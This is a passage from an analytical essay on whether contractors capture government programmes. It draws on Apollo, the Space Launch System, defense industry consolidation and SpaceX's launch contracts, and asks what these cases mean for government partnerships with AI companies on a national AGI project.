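Phillips's team understood North American's work well enough to conclude that the company could do it better with fewer people. Bell's committee had wanted agencies to keep this competence. But the team left the remedies to the company and recommended that NASA go ahead with a planned incentive contract for the spacecraft. A later contract would depend on performance.

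In a separate letter that NASA has also published, Phillips's superior, George Mueller, noted that the two Apollo projects made up 98 percent of the division's business. Losing NASA would have ruined the division, so the agency had great bargaining power over future work. But withholding a future contract would not deliver the spacecraft NASA already needed.

On January 27, 1967, a fire in a command module killed the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee during a test on the launch pad. The cabin held pure oxygen under pressure, and the hatch took at least 90 seconds to open. *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), a report by the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, faulted both the contractor and NASA. It criticised the spacecraft's wiring, workmanship and quality control, and noted that investigators had found a wrench socket inside the burned module. NASA itself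 had weighed the risks of the hatch design and had failed to classify the test as hazardous.

Most of the board that investigated the fire worked for NASA, but the senators considered it objective because it had criticised the agency as well as the company. It emerged only after the fire that Webb had apparently not known of Phillips's review. NASA's engineers could identify a failing contractor, but that was of limited use if Webb, who dealt with Congress and made the largest contract decisions, did not hear of their findings.

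North American then replaced the head of its space division, Harrison Storms, with William Bergen, a former president of Martin, as Time's *Corporations* reported. Webb told Congress that North American would remain the prime contractor but with a smaller share of Apollo, according to Time's *Space*. NASA hired Boeing to check that the rocket and spacecraft worked together, a job originally meant for North American, and gave General Electric a larger role in systems analysis. Apollo Explorer describes North American's contract position as already peculiar, because its incentive contract had expired on December 3, before the fire.

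Some staff at the Kennedy Space Center thought the Boeing contract was a public relations scheme to reassure Congress, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*. NASA still made the final technical decisions, but it was now paying one contractor to help supervise another.

NASA could put a competitor over North American and reduce its share of the work, but did not replace it. A new supplier would have had to take over a half-finished design with less than three years left before Kennedy's deadline. If changing the supplier of an established rocket such as Delta could take 18 months or more, changing the maker of the command module would probably have taken longer. The deadline therefore protected North American from replacement, but the company had not set the deadline and could not stop NASA from intervening in its business.

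### The production lines close

Apollo's contractors had lost much of their work before anyone reached the Moon. NASA's workforce, including contractors, fell from about 420,000 in early 1966 to 218,000 in 1969, and its share of the federal budget fell from 4.7 percent in 1966 to 1.5 percent in 1972. The agency suspended Saturn rocket production in autumn 1967 and never ordered a sixteenth Saturn V. Grumman almost left the space business after finishing its lunar module and an orbiting observatory.

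The aerospace industry had support in Congress. The chairmen of the four committees that reviewed NASA's budget all came from districts or regions with large NASA contracts. Congress restored money for a large solid-fuel motor that had no mission, and NASA funded another engine, the M-1, for more than two years after dropping the rocket that needed it. Bellcomm moved from Apollo to studies of the space shuttle and helped NASA plan what to do next. It closed in 1972, when its last contract extension ran out.

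These were small successes beside the loss of the Saturn V. Levine attributes the decline mainly to NASA's failure to offer a convincing plan for the years after Apollo and to the trust it lost over the fire. The Vietnam War and new social programmes also put pressure on the budget. Webb had avoided committing to a successor programme because supporters warned that doing so could lose Apollo the votes it still needed. The closures show that the companies could not make Congress pay to prolong the programme, though they may have tried.

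### The Space Launch System and commercial crew

NASA's later Moon rocket has been much harder to stop. In 2010 Congress ordered the agency to build what became the Space Launch System, using the space shuttle's existing contracts and technology where practicable. Senators from states with shuttle work championed the plan. Boeing builds the rocket's core stage under a cost-plus contract.

In 2018 NASA's inspector general projected that Boeing would spend at least $8.9 billion through 2021 on its contract for the Space Launch System (SLS) rocket, twice the original plan, and questioned some of the fees NASA had paid Boeing for good performance. In 2022 the office estimated that each of the first four launches would cost $4.1 billion, including the Orion capsule and ground systems. SLS first flew in November 2022, almost six years after the date Congress had set. In 2025 the White House proposed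 retiring the rocket after two more flights, but Congress funded later flights.

Legislators may have protected SLS for the jobs in their states, without much prompting from Boeing. SLS is still stronger evidence of capture than anything in Apollo's record, because the law favored incumbent suppliers from the start and the programme survived the president's attempt to end it.

For crew flights to the International Space Station, NASA set requirements and let companies design and own their spacecraft. In 2014 it signed fixed-price contracts worth up to $4.2 billion with Boeing and $2.6 billion with SpaceX. SpaceX first carried astronauts in 2020 and Boeing in 2024, but NASA brought Boeing's capsule home empty because of thruster problems. Boeing has lost more than $1.5 billion on the programme.

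NASA's inspector general reported in 2019 that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million above the fixed price for later flights, partly because it feared Boeing would drop out otherwise. Having a second supplier protected NASA more than the fixed-price contract did, because SpaceX could keep flying when Boeing could not.

| Question | Apollo's main firms | Space Launch System | Commercial crew |
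|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal, and who could end it? | The president and Congress, which cut it back early | Congress, which resisted the White House's attempt to end it | NASA, with money from Congress |
| Who owned the plant and the knowledge? | NASA owned inventions and major test sites; firms kept much of the expertise | NASA owns the rocket and its main factory; firms keep much of the expertise | The firms own their spacecraft |
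| What did the firm earn? | Costs plus a fee, increasingly tied to results | Costs plus fees, some of which the inspector general questioned | An agreed price; Boeing lost money |
| Could the government replace it? | Eventually, but hardly before the deadline | Only with great difficulty | Yes, while another firm was flying |
| Did it prolong or enlarge the programme? | Only at the margins | The programme outlived efforts to end it, but the firms' part is unclear | No clear sign |

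### Firms with other customers

Chessen and Martell prefer Apollo as a model because it was open and civilian. For controlling contractors, though, it matters more that NASA was the only customer for a Moon rocket. When NASA made future work depend on performance, it threatened nearly all the business of North American's space division. The same threat would matter much less to an AI company that earns most of its money from the public.

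In *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) put Apollo's cost at about $318 billion in today's dollars. They considered investment in AI roughly comparable in size, but pointed out that private industry was paying for it and employed most of the talent. This difference in funding is real, although Jeff Dean is Google's chief scientist and so has an interest in the partnership between government and industry that the paper recommends.

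Computer chips are a closer precedent for AI than the rockets are. Apollo and the Minuteman missile used more than 95 percent of the chips made in 1965, but by the end of the decade chip makers were moving into a much larger commercial market. AI companies would already have a commercial market when they entered a national AGI project. If Congress ended the project, as it ended Saturn production, the companies could continue the research with their own money.

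NASA's contracting methods would also be difficult to copy. Incentive contracts worked best when officials could define the result beforehand, and Levine found no way to reconcile fixed targets with changing research programs. A company could agree to a fixed price for building a data center, but it could hardly do so for discovering AGI. To judge the companies' work, the government would need people who had trained advanced models themselves, and it would have to offer them jobs as interesting as the companies could.

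Several AI companies make comparable models, which would give the government an advantage that NASA lacked in 1967. The Pentagon could turn to Anthropic's competitors in 2026, while NASA had no other command module to buy. That advantage would shrink if the project merged the leading companies, or if one company got so far into building a system that another could not take over. A race with China could then protect the contractor, as Kennedy's deadline protected North American.

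## Eisenhower's warning and the statistics of the defense market

Arms makers have had a permanent government customer since the Korean War, unlike Apollo's contractors, who lost theirs when Congress lost interest in the Moon. The arms makers' record therefore shows what companies can do when the government keeps buying. President Eisenhower warned that this arrangement was dangerous in his farewell address of January 17, 1961, and scholars have tried to measure the danger since.

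### What Eisenhower said

In the National Archives' transcript of *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, Eisenhower warned of the "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" that a large military and a large arms industry might acquire together. He thought the country needed both, and he did not accuse arms makers of having taken over the military. His military-industrial complex includes generals as much as executives, and it can gain influence without anyone plotting to. For example, a town that depends on a shipyard for jobs can sway its senator even if the shipyard hires no lobbyist.

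The speech does use the language of capture a few paragraphs later, but where Frazier applies it to private industry, Eisenhower feared that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". He also worried about the reverse, that federal money would come to dominate the nation's scholars.

Eisenhower's warning about a technical elite arguably fits a national AGI project better than his more famous warning about the military-industrial complex, because so much of the expertise is inside the AI companies. Scholars have mostly tested the more famous warning.

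### Profits, failures and follow-on orders

If contractors had captured weapons buying, they should have earned unusually high profits. George Stigler and Claire Friedland tested this in *Profits of Defense Contractors* (1971) by comparing the returns on leading contractors' shares with those on the New York Stock Exchange. The contractors' shares returned almost twice as much as the market in the 1950s, but only about as much in the 1960s.

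The 1960s result is weaker evidence against capture than it looks. Share prices already reflect the profits investors expect, so a company with a reliable flow of excessive profits can still give new shareholders an ordinary return. The high returns of the 1950s are ambiguous too, because investors may have underestimated how long the Cold War buildup would last.

Capture should also protect companies from failure. Eugene Gholz tested that in *The Curtiss-Wright Corporation and Cold War-Era Defense Procurement* (2000), using a company that ought to have been safe. Only one American corporation, General Motors, had received more in contracts during the Second World War. But Curtiss-Wright fell behind in jet aircraft and engines, and the military bought from its rivals. In 1948 the Air Force cancelled the company's last fighter, and Curtiss-Wright sold its aircraft business to North American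 Aviation. It survived as a much smaller supplier of parts.

This is a single case, but it is well chosen because the company's size and wartime connections did not save it. The Air Force also had many other aircraft makers to choose from at the time.

The political scientist James Kurth argued in *Why We Buy the Weapons We Do* (1973) that when a major production line neared the end of one contract, the government tended to give it another, often for a similar weapon. Lockheed, for example, built the Polaris submarine missile, then Poseidon, then Trident. On this "follow-on" account, the government protects a factory and its skilled workers, and the owner benefits.

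Later events fit Kurth's argument fairly well. According to *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025), Congress blocked Defense Secretary Dick Cheney's attempts to cancel whole programmes around the end of the Cold War, and the Clinton administration revived some that the previous administration had tried to end. In 1993 Clinton's officials backed a third Seawolf submarine largely to keep the Electric Boat shipyard in Connecticut working until the next class was ready.

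Timing alone cannot show who was responsible. The Navy would have wanted a successor to Polaris anyway, and officials had their own reasons for keeping a submarine yard open. Kurth's and Gholz's accounts are also compatible. The government could abandon Curtiss-Wright because it had alternatives, and the government became more protective of production lines as they grew scarce.

### How 51 contractors became 5

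Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, hosted a dinner at the Pentagon in 1993 for 20 to 25 industry leaders. Perry showed them a graph of how many more companies there were than the shrinking defense budget could support, and encouraged their companies to merge. The department would not choose the merger partners, but it would reimburse some restructuring costs, a policy that critics called "payoffs for layoffs". Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, named the dinner the Last Supper.

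The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), the usual source for figures on defense consolidation, counts 51 aerospace and defense prime contractors in the 1990s and five afterwards: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. Between 1990 and 2020, the number of tactical missile makers fell from 13 to 3 and the number of surface warship makers from 8 to 2. By 2020, only General Dynamics still built tracked combat vehicles.

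Other counts start higher. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that more than 75 firms shrank to the same five, although both figures come from the 2002 report of a federal commission on the aerospace industry. The counts probably differ because they start at different dates and include different kinds of firms. The commission referred to more than 70 suppliers in 1980, while the Pentagon counts only prime contractors and starts a decade later.

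Both counts overstate how concentrated the market is. The five largest contractors received 21.7 percent of Pentagon contract spending in 1990 and 31.3 percent in 2000. They dominate missiles and combat aircraft, but the Pentagon also buys fuel, construction and office support from thousands of other companies.

Mullins, a former Pentagon adviser now at Vanderbilt University, thinks the dinner gets too much of the blame. Perry's predecessors had told executives in 1992 that mergers were inevitable. The industry was also highly concentrated by then, with the top four firms holding 97 percent of the market for fighter aircraft and 99 percent for nuclear submarines in 1989. She cites Ryan Brady and Victoria Greenfield, who concluded that the industry would have consolidated with or without the Pentagon's approval, and Nayantara Hensel, who found that defense mergers tracked mergers in the wider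 economy more closely than they tracked defense spending.

Neither version describes capture. Contractors merged because their market was shrinking, and officials helped them. Mullins concedes that the Pentagon's support spared some mergers an antitrust challenge they deserved. In 1998, however, the Justice Department, with the Pentagon's backing, stopped Lockheed Martin from merging with Northrop Grumman.

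### What the mergers did to contracts and costs

The best evidence on the consequences comes from *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020), which uses records of 4.3 million contract actions from fiscal 1985 to 2001, sorted into 97 product markets. A simple comparison of concentrated and competitive markets would have been misleading, because a company that invents a better missile may both dominate its market and win orders without competition, even if concentration itself has no effect.

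They therefore looked at four large mergers: Northrop with Grumman, Lockheed with Martin Marietta, Boeing with McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon with Hughes Aircraft and the defense business of Texas Instruments. Each merger mattered a lot in some markets and hardly at all in others. Lockheed had 21.6 percent of spending on guided missiles and Martin Marietta had 4.9 percent, so their merger removed a real competitor. In guns and similar weapons, Martin Marietta had 20.7 percent and Lockheed had 0.02 percent, so the merger barely changed the market.

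Carril and Duggan measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares. It equals 1 for a monopoly and approaches 0 when there are many small firms. If two firms with shares *a* and *b* merge and nothing else changes, the index rises by

(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*.

The predicted rise is 2 × 0.216 × 0.049, or about 0.02, for guided missiles and less than 0.0001 for guns. Because it depends only on market shares before the merger, it doesn't reflect how well or badly the companies performed afterwards. Carril and Duggan used it to isolate the part of each market's concentration that came from the mergers, and then examined how contracting changed.

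When two firms that each held 10 percent of a market merged, which also raises the index by 0.02, the share of money awarded without competition or after a single bid rose by 6.8 percentage points, from an average of 42 percent. The share going to cost-plus contracts, under which the government bears the risk of overruns, rose by about 5 points from an average of 15 percent, an increase of about a third.

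Companies might have merged because they expected easier contracts, which would reverse cause and effect. The blocked merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman provided a test, because this explanation implies that the markets where the two companies overlapped should have changed as well. Those markets did not change in the same way. Carril and Duggan also ran the analysis on randomly generated mergers. About 4 percent of these produced a result as strong as the real one for competition, and 7.6 percent did for contract type, so the shift to cost-plus contracts is the less certain finding.

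Surprisingly, the mergers did not clearly raise costs. Spending fell in the markets they affected most, and the government modified contracts less often. But the records do not show quantities, so the government may have bought less. Carril and Duggan therefore examined 194 major weapon programmes, on which the Pentagon must report costs to Congress, and compared 118 run by merging companies with 76 run by others. After a merger, a programme's total cost rose by 1 to 2 percent relative to the comparison group, an amount they could not distinguish from zero.

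The mergers may still have cost the government money. The margin of error around the lower estimate runs from a fall of about 9 percent to a rise of about 12 percent, and 12 percent of a $10 billion programme is $1.2 billion. If the mergers also let other companies charge more, the comparison would miss it. The data stop in 2001, only four years after Boeing absorbed McDonnell Douglas, but the military may keep an aircraft for decades and pay its maker for parts and upgrades throughout.

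Carril and Duggan attribute the stable costs mainly to monopsony, since a contractor that overcharges its only large customer puts future orders at risk. They did not test this explanation, and savings from the mergers could have had the same effect. They also say consolidation may have made procurement more vulnerable to capture, but their data could not measure this. In 2022 the Department of Defense reported that studies had found no strong correlation between consolidation and programme prices. The same report cites Carril and Duggan elsewhere, so this may not be independent support.

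### Too few sellers or too few buyers

Sitaraman and Pascal attribute the contractors' power to the shortage of suppliers. An article in War on the Rocks goes further and describes the government as "perpetually captive to the prime's demands" when one company runs a programme without rivals. The Pentagon's figures support part of this. The department awards about 54 percent of its contract money competitively, but for major weapons and their upkeep the usual range is 15 to 40 percent. Once the military has chosen a fighter, the original maker is often the only company that can upgrade it. Officials also complain that suppliers use their rights over designs and technical data to keep competitors out.

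Lock-in can occur even in routine services. In 1982 the Army hired a Northrop subsidiary to provide food, laundry, transport and maintenance at Fort Eustis in Virginia, after the company bid $13.9 million less than the estimated cost of using government employees. The contract was cost-plus, and the work cost $600,000 more than it would have with government employees. By the time the contract expired, the Army no longer had the staff to compete for the next one.

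In *The Defense Reformation* (2024), Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, blames the government as buyer. He argues that the worst result of the Last Supper was "the rise of the government Monopsony", not reduced competition. In his view, the monopsony cut defense off from commercial innovation and drove away inventive founders and engineers. Sankar has an obvious interest in the matter, but his company also has some experience with it. In 2016 Palantir had to sue the Army under a 1994 law that favors commercial products before it could win a contract.

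Sankar thus condemns the same buying power that Carril and Duggan credit with restraining costs. Both could be right, since a sole customer can bargain down the price of a familiar weapon and still be bad at recognising the value of a new one. His history is less convincing, because the government was the only buyer of most weapons long before 1993, and the Clinton administration then adopted much of what he recommends, including fewer military specifications and a legal preference for commercial goods.

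In the Foreign Affairs article *What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong About National Security*, Mullins (2026) argues that those reforms failed because the government was dismissing the people who had to carry them out. The Pentagon's acquisition workforce shrank by half between 1989 and 1999. She also points out that the newcomers have been consolidating. Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, has bought nine companies since 2017, and Palantir has bought seven since 2013. Mullins is not neutral, since Sitaraman commented on her earlier paper and shares her preference for building up the state. But the staffing figures are hard to dispute, and the loss of in-house competence matters under either interpretation.

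### How SpaceX broke a monopoly

In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their rocket businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA). The Pentagon supported the deal, which left it with one supplier for launching its most important satellites. At the end of 2013 the Air Force committed to buying 36 rocket cores from ULA without competition.

SpaceX sued in April 2014 and dropped the case the following January, after the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition. In May 2015 the Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket for military satellites. In 2016 SpaceX won its first contract to launch a GPS satellite, for $82.7 million. Air Force officials said the price was about 40 percent below what they had been paying. In April 2025 the Space Force assigned 28 of 54 future missions to SpaceX, 19 to ULA, and 7 to Blue Origin.

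The Pentagon's supplier counts show the number of launch companies falling from six to two, Boeing and Lockheed Martin, because the counts include only expendable rockets. Acquisition Talk's *What’s missing from analysis of competition in the defense industry?* (2022) calls the exclusion of SpaceX "almost hilarious", since reusable rockets had changed the market.

ULA's owners were among the best-connected contractors in the country and still lost their monopoly, which counts against the idea that incumbents can always keep rivals out. But SpaceX was not certified until nine years after the merger, and it had private investors, commercial customers and NASA contracts to support it in the meantime. Sankar can fairly cite this as a case of a customer being slow to accept a better product, though the Air Force had put itself in that position by approving a monopoly.

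| Question | Large weapon makers | Military launch, 2006–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal, and who could end it? | The Pentagon and Congress, which has sometimes refused to end programmes | The Air Force, later the Space Force |
| Who owned the plant and the knowledge? | Mostly the firms, which often control the technical data too | The firms |
| What did the firm earn? | High share returns in the 1950s, ordinary ones in the 1960s; later mergers brought more cost-plus contracts | Prices fell once SpaceX could bid |
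| Could the government replace it? | Yes in 1948; rarely now, once a weapon is in production | Not until a rival qualified, after nine years |
| Did it prolong or enlarge the programme? | Orders sometimes kept production lines open, but the firms' part is hard to separate from that of Congress | No clear sign |

### What AI contractors spend on influence

AI companies are still minor defense contractors. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists examined nine that had recently won awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a company that had. In the last fiscal year, the Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion for their work, about 0.6 percent of a budget of nearly $1 trillion. The companies' spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, they and their employees increased their campaign contributions to the members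 of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60 percent, though the five big contractors still spend far more.

These figures show that the companies want influence and will pay for it, but not that any official decided differently as a result. Companies often hire lobbyists after they win contracts, because they have something to protect. The Bulletin also picked its nine companies from among the winners, so rapid growth was likely, and some of the leading AI companies barely existed ten years ago. Better evidence would be a decision that officials changed after a company lobbied them, preferably to a position they had previously resisted.

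The nearest candidate is the Pentagon's growing use of "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most contracting rules, including the law that normally requires competition. Sankar urged a Senate subcommittee in 2023 to encourage them, and in 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software. But Pentagon staff had seen a use for these agreements by 2016, so the change looks less like the result of lobbying. Staff at the Pentagon's new Silicon Valley office had found that companies there did not need military business enough to put up with the usual process. Lauren Dailey, a procurement specialist in the office, noticed that a new law let officials move a successful prototype made under such an agreement straight into production without another competition.

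The department signed about $18 billion of these agreements in 2024, and congressional auditors found the following year that it still lacked reliable data on them. Officials devised the terms to attract companies, and an AI company that reaches production under them could become very hard to replace and so gain the kind of influence that Eisenhower called "unsought".
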